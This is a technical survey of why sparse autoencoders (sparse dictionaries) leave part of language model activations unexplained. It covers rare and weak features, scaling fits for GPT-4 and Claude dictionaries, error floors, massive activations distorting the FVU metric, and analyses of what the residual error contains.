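# Rare and weak features and the unexplained variance that sparse dictionaries leave in language model activations

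## Sparse dictionaries and what they leave unexplained

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to split the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, into parts a person can interpret. It rebuilds each internal state of the model as a sum of a few items from a long learned list, so researchers also call it a sparse dictionary. The rebuilt state almost never matches the original exactly. The difference shrinks slowly as the dictionary grows, and the language model predicts text worse when the rebuilt state replaces the original. The dictionary's items alone therefore give an incomplete account of the model.

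### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a vector for each token, called the token's activation, which contains a few thousand numbers in a mid-sized model. Most work on sparse autoencoders uses activations from the residual stream, the running sum that every layer reads from and writes to.

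Single entries of the vector seldom mean anything on their own. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is that the meaningful units are directions in the vector space, and that these directions do not line up with the individual entries. A feature, on this view, is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this text is in French". Each feature $i$ has a direction $d_i$ and a strength $f_i$ on the current token, and the activation is approximately the sum

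$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i ,$$

where $b$ is a constant vector.

Nobody has a fully satisfactory definition of "feature". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) considers three. The first counts any function of the input, which makes a mixture of "cat" and "car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which excludes whatever a model has discovered and people have not. The third, which the paper loosely adopts, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron of their own. The true list of features in a real language model is unknown under any of these definitions, and this causes most of the difficulty in studying the variance that sparse dictionaries leave unexplained.

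A space with 3,000 dimensions has only 3,000 mutually perpendicular directions, yet a language model plausibly represents far more properties than that. Under the superposition hypothesis, the model uses directions that are only nearly perpendicular, and the number of these grows exponentially with the dimension. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features, each either present or absent, share a single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive value means that feature 1 is present, and a negative value means that feature 2 is. The scheme fails only when both are present and cancel, which happens on one token in 10,000 if each occurs independently on 1% of tokens. Elhage and colleagues found the same tradeoff in trained networks. A network with two dimensions for five features of differing importance stored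 only the two most important when the features were often present, but stored all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time.

The price of superposition is interference, meaning that one active feature looks like slight activity in the features whose directions overlap with it.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If activations are sums of a few directions from a very long list, we can try to recover the list from a large sample of activations. Bricken and colleagues tried this on a one-layer model with 512 neurons, using 8 billion activations and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 entries. Their autoencoder has four parts, which most later designs keep.

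The encoder multiplies the activation $x$ by a weight matrix, which gives one score per dictionary entry. An activation function then sets most scores to zero. The decoder multiplies the surviving scores by the entries' learned directions and adds them up to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce a loss, which combines the squared distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ with some pressure towards few active entries. In symbols, the original version is

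$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{dec}},$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The term $\lVert z \rVert_1$ is the sum of the scores, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily it weighs.

Each entry of $z$ is called a latent rather than a feature because it may or may not correspond to anything the model itself represents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example using artificial activations with 3,200 known features that were all equally frequent. A BatchTopK dictionary, which fixes the number of active latents across a batch of tokens, explained about 67% of the variance but matched only 3 of the 3,200 features. Shi and colleagues note that the TopK type described below recovered 99.9% of them in the same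 setting, so the architecture matters a great deal in this setting.

The L1 penalty adds to the unexplained variance through a side effect called shrinkage. For a feature of strength $a$ whose direction is perpendicular to the others, the latent value $z$ that minimises $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ is $a - \lambda/2$. Every active latent is therefore too small by $\lambda/2$, and a feature weaker than $\lambda/2$ disappears from the reconstruction.

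Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided the penalty altogether. Their TopK autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest scores on each token and sets the rest to zero:

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}})), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 .$$

The experimenter chooses the number of active latents directly, and nothing pushes their values down.

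A fixed budget is awkward if some tokens involve more features than others. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, instead gave each latent its own learned threshold $\theta$:

$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(u) = \begin{cases} u & \text{if } u > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_0 .$$

Here $u$ is the encoder's score before the activation function, and $\lVert z \rVert_0$ counts the active latents regardless of their size. The separate threshold is meant for a latent whose score is high when its feature is present and low, but still positive, when the feature is absent. A plain ReLU lets those low scores through. Lowering the encoder's bias removes them but also lowers every correct value, whereas a separate threshold removes them without changing the high scores.

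Thresholds are hard to train because a tiny change in $\theta$ has no effect on most tokens and so gives no gradient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues use the tokens whose scores fall in a narrow window around the threshold to estimate the average effect of changing it. On Google's Gemma 2 9B, their dictionaries reconstructed activations at least as accurately as TopK dictionaries with the same number of active latents.

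A count penalty also sets a minimum strength. Switching on a latent adds $\lambda$ to the penalty and removes $a^2$ from the squared error, so in the simple perpendicular case it lowers the total loss only when $a$ exceeds $\sqrt{\lambda}$.

### Measuring a dictionary and its error

The width of a dictionary, $n$, is its number of latents. L0 is the average number of latents active per token, which equals $k$ in a TopK dictionary. Researchers choose the width, so a dictionary with 16 million latents is not evidence that the model has 16 million features.

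Some latents may also be dead, which in the convention Gao and colleagues follow means that they have not fired in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents were dead. They reduced this to 7% in a 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4, partly by adding a second loss that trains dead latents to reproduce the current error. Bricken and colleagues had earlier reset dead latents periodically to match activations that the dictionary reconstructed poorly.

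For the error itself the standard measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over tokens. Zero is a perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than always predicting the mean.

Suppose an activation contains four features with perpendicular directions and strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1, so that $x = (4, 3, 2, 1)$. If the dictionary has accurate latents for only the first three, its reconstruction is $\hat{x} = (4, 3, 2, 0)$ and the error vector is $x - \hat{x} = (0, 0, 0, 1)$. The squared error is 1 and the squared length of $x$ is $16 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 30$, so on this token the error is 3.3% of the activation's squared length. FVU averages over the whole dataset. If the variance of the activations is 30, the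 fourth feature appears at strength 1 on one token in ten, and the dictionary makes no other mistakes, the mean squared error is 0.1 and the FVU is $0.1/30$, or about 0.33%.

Superposition complicates this because feature directions can overlap. Suppose the fourth direction has a cosine of 0.1 with the first. An encoder that measures the activation along the first direction then gets 4.1 instead of 4. The squared error falls from 1 to 0.99, but the value of a correctly learned latent is wrong by 2.5%. The remaining latents can thus absorb part of a missing feature, and FVU does not count that part as error.

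FVU also gives most weight to the directions that vary most, and in some models a single direction accounts for nearly all the variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports dictionaries for the open model Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the variance. Almost all of that variance lies along one direction, which the dictionaries reconstruct nearly perfectly. They leave 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained, about 890 times the overall FVU. FVU values from different models, or from activations prepared in different ways, may not be comparable.

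### Rare features and weak features

A feature can be hard to capture because it is rare or because it is weak when it occurs. Elhage and colleagues varied these properties separately in their toy networks, treating the first as how often a feature is present and the second as how much it matters to the loss. Rare and weak features also look quite different in a dictionary's error.

A feature that adds strength $s$ on a share $p$ of tokens contributes $s^2 p(1-p)$ to the variance. If no latent represents the feature, it adds the same amount to the mean squared error, because the dictionary's constant vector can absorb the feature's average. A rare feature, such as the name of one small village, that has strength 5 on one token in 10,000 contributes about $25 \times 0.0001 = 0.0025$. A weak feature, such as a slight marker of formal prose, that has strength 0.1 on half of all tokens also contributes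 $0.01 \times 0.25 = 0.0025$. Missing either one raises the FVU by the same amount, but the missing village name leaves an error of almost zero on 9,999 tokens and about 5 on the remaining one, whereas the missing marker leaves an error of 0.05 on every token.

Rare and weak features also need different remedies. A rare feature needs its own latent and enough examples to train it. Gao and colleagues trained their largest dictionary on 40 billion tokens, so a feature that occurs once in a billion tokens would have appeared about 40 times. A weak feature can be common and have an accurate latent but still end up in the error, because stronger features take up all the active latents the dictionary allows. In the four-feature example, a TopK dictionary with $k = 3$ would leave the same error vector even if it had a perfect fourth latent. Raising $k$ helps with that feature, but widening the dictionary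 does not. Gao and colleagues consider it an advantage of TopK that it removes small activations, because the examples on which a latent still fires are easier to interpret.

Weak features can still be important. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers split vectors that stand for concepts in a language model into a small component, chosen for its influence on the model's output, and a remainder. The small component accounted for a median of 6 to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for the corresponding component of another concept put that concept among the model's top five outputs on 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so on 5%.

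### Three observations about the remainder

Some error persists as dictionaries widen. Gao and colleagues found that a falling power law fit their measurements much better once they added a constant, which represents an error floor that more latents would not remove. They had not been sure beforehand that there should be one.

Learned latents also fire at very unequal rates. *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) ranked the latents of three TopK dictionaries by how often they fire and found that, through the middle of the ranking, frequency falls roughly in inverse proportion to rank. Under an exact inverse law, the latent at rank 1,000 fires a tenth as often as the one at rank 100, but ranks 1,000 to 10,000 together fire about as often as ranks 100 to 1,000. Such a distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that its many rare latents together account for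 a sizeable share of all firings. If the model's own features follow the same pattern, a dictionary of any finite width will miss some of them.

Small networks trained on clean algorithmic tasks, such as addition modulo a prime, do not show this kind of unexplained variance. They need only a few features, which occur about equally often in the training examples, so a small dictionary can cover them all.

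The splice loss gap is the increase in a model's next-token prediction loss when researchers replace its activations with the dictionary's reconstructions while it runs. If the loss is 2.0 with the original activations and 2.2 with the reconstructions, the gap is 0.2. FVU cannot replace this measurement, because a dictionary might reconstruct most of the variance and still miss the features that matter most for the model's behaviour.

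### Two meanings of "dark matter"

Researchers often call what dictionaries miss "dark matter", and they use the phrase for two different things. Chris Olah introduced it in Anthropic's July 2024 *Circuits Updates* to describe features too rare for a dictionary to find. Claude, Anthropic's language model, can answer questions about details of San Francisco far more obscure than anything in a dictionary of 13 million latents. Olah suggested that these rare features might be the vast majority, though individually less important. He was drawing on the older astronomical sense of the term, matter that nobody observes directly but whose influence is visible.

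*Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, October 2024) uses "dark matter" for all the variance in activations that a dictionary fails to explain. That includes missing features, but also errors that the dictionary itself introduces and any dense component, meaning a part of the activation that is not a sum of a few directions.

A dictionary can miss many features and still leave little variance unexplained. Suppose Olah's dark matter consists of a million features that a dictionary misses, each with strength 5 on one token in a billion. Together they add only about 0.025 to the mean squared error, less than 0.1% of a variance of 30. Random noise across all dimensions raises the unexplained variance but contains no features. The FVU therefore doesn't measure how many features a dictionary has missed.

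## How much variance stays unexplained as dictionaries grow

Much of the evidence on how reconstruction error changes with dictionary width comes from experiments that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2024. OpenAI's experiments are more detailed. According to the curve its researchers fitted, a dictionary with a million latents still leaves about 28% to 36% of the variance in GPT-4's activations unexplained, depending on how many latents may be active at once. Researchers later found that the usual way of reporting this error understates it many times over in some models.

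### Width and error in GPT-4

Gao and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries on GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the model, using 64-token pieces of text. They first rescaled every activation to the same norm, then measured error as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) in the rescaled activations.

In one set of experiments they fixed a compute budget and looked for the lowest error that it could buy. Apart from the smallest dictionaries, the results followed the curve

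$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\, C^{-0.084},$$

where $C$ is the compute spent on the dictionary as a fraction of the compute spent on pretraining GPT-4. The exponent is negative, so more compute lowers the error, but the slope is very shallow. At a ten-millionth of GPT-4's pretraining compute the fit gives an error of 0.31. A hundred times as much compute brings it to 0.24. Matching GPT-4's entire pretraining budget would bring it to about 0.15, of which 0.09 is the constant.

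In another set they trained each dictionary until its error stopped improving, which shows how good a reconstruction their method can reach at a given width. Here they fitted the error as a joint function of the width $n$ and the number of active latents $k$:

$$L(n,k) = e^{-0.50 \,+\, 0.26 \ln k \,-\, 0.017 \ln n \,-\, 0.042 \ln k \ln n} + e^{-1.32 \,-\, 0.085 \ln k}.$$

The last term does not contain $n$, so it is the error floor. For any fixed $k$, the rest is an ordinary power law in the width. Putting in two values of $k$ gives

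$$L(n,32) \approx 1.49\, n^{-0.163} + 0.20, \qquad L(n,128) \approx 2.14\, n^{-0.221} + 0.18.$$

| Active latents | Floor | Total error at 32,768 latents | Total error at 1,048,576 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| 128 | 0.18 | 0.39 | 0.28 |

Making the dictionary 32 times as wide removes about a quarter of the error at $k = 32$ and slightly more at $k = 128$. At a million latents, the floor makes up more than half of the remaining error. A larger $k$ steepens the curve, because the coefficient of $\ln k \ln n$ is negative, and lowers the floor, because the coefficient of $\ln k$ in the last term is negative. The formula applies only while $k$ is small compared with the number of dimensions, because reconstruction becomes trivial as $k$ approaches that number. In GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions, the trends bend noticeably at $k = 512$.

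Doubling a dictionary's width also roughly triples the compute needed to train it. For GPT-4 dictionaries with $n$ latents, the number of tokens needed before the error stops improving grows as about $n^{0.65}$, and the compute per token grows with $n$. Gao and colleagues note that the token trend must break eventually, because otherwise the number of training tokens per latent would shrink towards zero. They lacked the compute to train their 16-million-latent dictionary to convergence, and they left it out of the fitted series.

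They also warn against comparing errors across widths as if nothing else had changed. Selecting a token's active latents from a longer list conveys more information. Choosing 32 latents from 16.8 million instead of 131,072 adds 7 bits per latent, or 224 bits per token. Some of the improvement from greater width would therefore appear even if the additional latents matched nothing in the model.

The activations of larger language models are harder to reconstruct. Gao and colleagues trained dictionaries with $k = 32$ on a series of models that share GPT-4's design but differ in size. The larger models needed more latents to reach the same error, and their error fell less steeply as the dictionaries grew. If that trend has continued, a dictionary of a given size explains less of the variance in a current frontier model's activations than in GPT-4's.

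Reconstruction error also depends on a token's position in the text and on the layer. In GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, perhaps because more features are present by then, and that the error grows through the network until the last two layers. Errors measured on 64-token pieces may therefore be lower than errors on long documents.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and a four-layer model

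Anthropic's largest published dictionaries from the same year are wider than OpenAI's, but their error is reported less precisely. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized production model. The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. Each averaged fewer than 300 active latents per token and explained at least 65% of the variance, leaving up to 35% unexplained. The paper gives the same bound for all three, so it doesn't show how quickly the error fell as width increased.

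Dead latents make the nominal widths misleading. After training, about 2% of the latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest dictionary, with 34 million latents, therefore had about 12 million working latents. It was 32 times as wide as the smallest but had only about 11 times as many working latents.

Templeton and colleagues also found that the training loss falls approximately as a power law in compute when the compute is split well between width and training time. This loss is the squared error plus an L1 penalty, so it can fall because the feature activations become sparser, even if the FVU does not improve.

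The same applies to the scaling study that researchers at Anthropic released in April 2024, which guided the work on Claude. They trained dictionaries on a four-layer language model and tracked the squared error plus five times the L1 penalty. They also listed errors for dictionaries with 131,072 latents and different penalties. On the residual stream, a weak penalty gave 82 active latents per token and an error of 9.5%, a medium penalty gave 33 and 16%, and a strong penalty gave 9 and 25%. Changing the penalty alone changed the error by a factor of 2.7, more than a 32-fold change in width does in the GPT-4 fit.

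These numbers also show roughly how much the error depends on the subject model. At the same width and nearly the same number of active latents, the joint law for GPT-4 gives an error of about 42%, compared with 16% for the four-layer model. The comparison is loose because the two groups used different dictionary designs, and because OpenAI scaled each activation to the same length while Anthropic multiplied a whole dataset by a single constant.

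Even the number of active latents is an unreliable basis for comparison. The Anthropic researchers mention cases where halving the width and doubling the training time changed the squared error and the L1 penalty by less than 1% but cut the number of active latents by 30%.

### The error floor

The floor in the GPT-4 fit is the main reason in these studies to think that some variance will remain however wide a dictionary becomes. Gao and colleagues did not expect a floor, because a large enough dictionary can reconstruct any activation perfectly. They describe the extreme case of an infinitely wide dictionary with $k = 1$, which can give every possible activation its own latent. Its FVU would be zero, but it would explain nothing, since each latent would represent a single activation rather than a property that many inputs share.

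Nobody could build anything close to that dictionary. Classical results on approximating random vectors in $d$ dimensions by a list of $n$ vectors give an error that falls as about $n^{-2/d}$. For unstructured data with 768 dimensions, halving the error at $k = 1$ would take roughly $2^{384}$ times as many latents. But the example shows that the constant in the fit cannot be a strict floor. The constant can only represent error that falls too slowly for the fit to distinguish from a constant.

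Unstructured noise would behave this way, and Gao and colleagues suspect that it causes the floor. They hypothesize that activations contain components with varying amounts of structure, and that adding latents reduces the error less for the less structured ones. To test the extreme case, they trained dictionaries with $k = 32$ on random 768-dimensional Gaussian vectors. The error fell as $n^{-0.04}$, compared with about $n^{-0.26}$ on activations from GPT-2 small, which have the same number of dimensions. Doubling the dictionary width $n$ therefore removes about 16% of the error on GPT-2 activations but less than 3% on noise.

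The unexplained variance in a sum of structured activity and noise would therefore fall as a power law at first and then flatten, as the GPT-4 curve does. The experiment shows that noise could produce this bend, but not that GPT-4's activations contain noise. Other things could also flatten the curve, such as a very large number of rare features. The unexplained variance of noise also falls as dictionaries grow, but with an exponent of $-0.04$, halving it takes about 34 million times as many latents.

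A fitted floor is weak evidence for other reasons too, mainly because the experiments come nowhere near it. In the joint fit at $k = 128$, the part of the error that depends on width is still 0.10 at a million latents. Reducing it to 0.01 would take about 36 billion latents.

The two fits for GPT-4 also give different limits for the error. With unlimited compute, the best dictionary would be infinitely wide and fully trained, so both curves should approach the same value for the same $k$. But the compute curve approaches 0.09, while the joint curve approaches 0.20 at $k = 32$ and 0.18 at $k = 128$. The joint curve would approach 0.09 only at a $k$ of about 360,000, far outside the range where it applies.

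Fixing $k$ can itself produce an apparent floor, because weak features that do not fit within the budget stay in the error at any width. The fitted floor falls slowly as $k$ grows, by about 11% when $k$ quadruples.

A slow power law with no floor can look almost the same as a curve with a floor over the range that people can measure. For example, a pure power law drawn through the end points of the joint curve at $k = 128$, at 32,768 and 1,048,576 latents, has an exponent of about $-0.10$ and differs from the joint curve by at most about 2% between them. At a trillion latents, the curve with a floor gives an error of 0.18 and the pure power law gives 0.07. Gao and colleagues found that adding a constant substantially improved their fits, so the bend in their data is probably real. But they describe their individual fits as noisy, especially for GPT-4, and a bend within the measured range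 does not determine what happens far beyond it.

Dead latents can also bend the curve of error against dictionary size. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026), Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan trained GPT-2 dictionaries with 1,536, 3,072 and 6,144 latents, using ten random starting points for each size. The first doubling cut the error by 15% and the second by only 12%, as if the error were approaching a floor. But by their count, the widest dictionary had only about 4,850 live latents. When the error is expressed as a power of the number of live latents, the exponents for the two steps are $-0.27$ and $-0.25$, so most of the flattening disappears.

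### When one direction holds most of the variance

These figures are shares of the total variance, and in many models most of that total lies along one direction. This comes from massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few entries of the activation vector on a few tokens, often the first token of a text. The model's early layers write these values, which draw attention to the tokens that carry them. Attention heads can use those tokens as a default target, known as an attention sink.

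Delisle and Tan found that the first principal component, the direction of greatest variance, accounted for between about 70% and 99.9% of the activation variance in the middle layers of ten open models. A dictionary that reproduces this direction well can therefore have a very low fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) even if it reproduces the rest poorly.

The size of the distortion follows from a short calculation. Split each error vector into a part along the dominant direction and a part perpendicular to it. The two parts are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to the squared length of the whole error. Let $V$ be the total variance and $w_1$ the share of it along the dominant direction, which leaves $(1 - w_1)V$ for everything else. Write $\mathrm{FVU}_{1}$ for the unexplained fraction along the dominant direction and $\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}$ for the unexplained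 fraction of the rest, which Delisle and Tan call the content. Then

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\, \mathrm{FVU}_{1} + (1 - w_1)\, \mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}} .$$

If the dictionary reproduces the dominant direction almost perfectly, the first term is close to zero and

$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{content}}}{\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1} .$$

In their dictionaries, less than 0.3% of the total error was along the dominant direction, and the measured ratios matched this formula to within 0.2%.

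Qwen-2.5-7B is the most extreme case, where the ratio is about 890. Its dominant direction holds 99.888% of the variance, so everything else holds 0.112%. Leaving 33% of that remainder unexplained adds only 0.037 percentage points to the overall FVU.

| Model | Variance along one direction | Unexplained, overall | Unexplained outside that direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 891 |
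| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 31 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 95.5% | 1.28% | 28.4% | 22 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.67% | 21.7% | 3.3 |

Qwen-2.5-7B has by far the best overall reconstruction of these five models, but the worst outside the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan's dictionaries left 12% to 33% of the content variance unexplained across the models they tested.

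These dictionaries are small, with four latents per model dimension (about 2,000 to 33,000 in total) and 64 active per token, and they were trained on only five million activations from Wikipedia text. Larger ones would have lower error. In GPT-2, doubling the width lowered the content error from 14.9% to 13.1%, and doubling the number of active latents instead lowered it to 11.3%. The percentages are best read as a correction to the overall FVU of the same dictionaries, not as an estimate of the lowest error the method can reach.

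Still, the dictionaries do much better than simpler methods with the same number of coefficients. Delisle and Tan compared them with principal component analysis, which describes activations using the directions of greatest variance. Even with the best 64 directions selected separately for each token, principal component analysis left 36% of the content variance unexplained in GPT-2 and 47% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The dictionaries left 14% and 32% unexplained on the same data.

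The corrected figures also support Gao and colleagues' finding about model size. Within the Pythia family, the content error is 15% for the model with 160 million parameters, 23% for the one with 1.4 billion and 28% for the one with 6.9 billion. In this comparison, dictionary width grew in proportion to the model's dimensions but the number of active latents stayed at 64, so some of the increase may only mean that larger models need more active latents.

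### What this does to published figures

Massive activations distort some published FVUs more than others, depending on how the researchers prepared the activations. Delisle and Tan calculated the ratio of the error outside the dominant direction to the overall error for several public collections of dictionaries. The median ratio was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, which Google released in 2025 for its Gemma models, and 1.5 for a set of Pythia dictionaries. It was between 1.02 and 1.05 for the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries.

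The largest ratio, about 99, came from Qwen Scope, a collection released in 2026. Its creators removed activations of extreme length during training but did not state the cutoff. Delisle and Tan applied cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length, and each removed only about 0.8% of the activations at the early and middle layers they tested. Removing them lowered the ratio at those layers from between 92 and 220 to about 1.03. The usefulness of Qwen Scope's overall FVU therefore depends on whether these few activations are included.

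For OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the error outside the dominant direction is 10.9 times the overall error on the original activations, but only 1.03 times the overall error on activations rescaled to equal length, as the dictionaries require. Gao and colleagues rescaled GPT-4's activations in the same way, so massive activations probably have little effect on the errors of 28% to 47% in their fit. Differences in rescaling may also explain why the GPT-4 errors look so much worse than the overall errors for some far smaller dictionaries.

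Dropping the first token of each text lowers the share of variance along the dominant direction from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The share also varies by layer in Pythia-1.4B, where one direction holds over 90% of the variance at an early and a middle layer but only 11% at the last.

### Training without the dominant direction

Delisle and Tan's remedy, which they call bypass, changes the training data but not the dictionary's design. They subtract each activation's component along the dominant direction, train the dictionary on the remainder, and add the component back to the reconstruction. The language model still receives the large values it relies on, but the dictionary does not have to represent them.

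With 64 active latents both with and without bypass, bypass lowered the content error in every model. The error fell by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 33.0% to 21.8%. It fell by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other models, so most of their content error has some other cause.

The gain comes largely from freeing latents to represent other parts of the activation. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active latents in a standard dictionary overlap with the dominant direction. But bypass adds one number per token, the size of the removed component. When Delisle and Tan compensated by allowing only 63 active latents, 99% of the improvement remained in Qwen-2.5-7B and 68% to 80% remained in the three other models they checked.

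Bypass also reduced the splice loss gap, by 44% for Qwen-2.5-7B (from 0.115 to 0.065) and by 0.6% to 11% for the other models.

Reproducibility changed the most. Training the same dictionary again from a different random starting point gives partly different latents. Delisle and Tan count a latent as shared if the other dictionary contains one whose direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with it. In GPT-2, 47% of all latents were shared, compared with only 5.5% of the 50 latents whose removal hurt the model's predictions most.

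The cause is that a dictionary can rebuild a single direction in infinitely many ways. Suppose the activation is $a v$, where $v$ is the dominant direction and $a$ is positive, and take any direction $u$ perpendicular to it. Two latents with directions

$$d_{\pm} = \cos\theta\, v \pm \sin\theta\, u$$

reconstruct the activation exactly if each has the value $a / (2\cos\theta)$, because their components along $u$ cancel. Any choice of $u$ and $\theta$ works equally well, so different training runs settle on different pairs. If someone then removes one of the two latents to see how much it matters, the cancellation fails and the reconstruction acquires a large component along $u$. The latent therefore seems very important, although the model may not use $u$ at all.

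With bypass, the shared fraction of the 50 most important latents rose to 73% in GPT-2 and 99.5% in Qwen-2.5-7B. The shared fraction of the whole dictionary changed much less, staying between 44% and 68% across models, so bypass does not make dictionaries reproducible in general.

Delisle and Tan tested their explanation by adding a small penalty on the size of the latent values. Two tilted latents need a total activation of $a/\cos\theta$, while one latent aligned with $v$ needs only $a$, so the penalty favours the aligned one. On GPT-2, the shared fraction of the top 50 latents rose from 6% to 95%, while the error changed by less than 1%. Dictionaries with almost identical FVU can therefore differ in which latents matter most.

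Overall FVU can even rank dictionaries in the wrong order. Delisle and Tan also tried whitening the activations of Qwen-2.5-7B before training, which rescales them so that all directions have similar variance. Whitening lowered the error outside the dominant direction by 39% but raised the overall error to 2.4 times its previous value, so selecting by overall FVU would have ruled out the whitened dictionary.

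### Untrained networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested whether a low FVU shows that a dictionary has captured what the language model learned. They trained dictionaries on networks that had learned little or nothing. The experiments used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and TopK dictionaries with $k = 32$, trained on the residual stream at several layers.

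They compared each trained model with three other versions. The first had all its weights replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance. The second was randomized the same way but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. The third was the model before training. They also ran a control that kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appeared.

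The dictionaries explained broadly similar shares of the variance in the trained and randomised networks, but often far less in the control. Activations were thus easy to reconstruct largely because the input was regular, with each token entering the network as the same vector every time, and much less because of the trained weights.

Random weights need not destroy this regularity. If an input is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$ with only a few non-zero entries in $z$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z$, which is a sum with the same few coefficients along different directions. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found that the output of a random nonlinear network could be as easy to describe sparsely as its input, or easier. They leave open whether random networks mainly preserve this structure or add to it.

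The dictionaries still differed in what they had learned. Latents in randomised networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens, while those in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. Heap and colleagues therefore conclude only that the aggregate scores do not show this difference, not that dictionaries fail on trained models.

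A low fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) shows that a dictionary can describe the activations compactly, which can be true even of a network that has learned nothing. It would be more informative to report how much better the dictionary does on the trained model than on a randomised copy. A high FVU is also ambiguous, because the dictionary may have missed learned structure or the activations may have no sparse structure to find.

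The comparison may also hide real differences between trained and random networks. In the middle layers of the trained Pythia models, Delisle and Tan found 82% to 96% of the variance along one direction, so the overall share that a dictionary explains there depends mostly on how well it reproduces that direction. The networks could differ considerably in the remaining variance with little effect on that share.

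## What the reconstruction error is made of

Scaling curves measure the size of the reconstruction error but not what it contains. Engels and colleagues therefore studied the error vector, $e(x) = x - \hat{x}$, and found that a linear function of the original activation predicted about half of it. In the layers where they had the most dictionaries to compare, the other half barely shrank as the dictionaries grew wider.

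They studied 329 dictionaries from two public collections. Those from Gemma Scope are JumpReLU dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 2B and 9B (2 billion and 9 billion parameters), and those from Llama Scope are TopK dictionaries with 50 active latents for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They ran the models on 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile, an open collection of text. They discarded the first 200 tokens of each passage, because early tokens are easier to reconstruct, which left about 247,000 activations. They fitted each regression on 150,000 of these and scored it on the other 97,000.

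The scores below are $R^2$ values, the share of the target's variance that a regression predicts on the held-out tokens. The tokens were split at random, so the held-out tokens came from the same 300 passages as the others, and the scores may be somewhat higher than they would be on new text. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that massive activations hardly change the error scores of Gemma Scope and Llama Scope, so they matter less here.

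### Predicting the error from the activation

The simplest regression predicts only the size of the error. It looks for a direction $a$ whose dot product with the activation matches the squared length of the error vector (all the regressions on activations also include a constant):

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}\left(a^\top x - \lVert e(x) \rVert_2^2\right)^2 .$$

Engels and colleagues report an $R^2$ between 0.70 and 0.95 for predictions from the activation. It is low at the start of the network, 0.8 to 0.95 through most of it, and drops steeply in the last few layers. Simpler predictors, such as the length of the activation, the number of active latents or the model's loss on the token, do worse. Token identity does better than the activation in the first few layers and worse after that.

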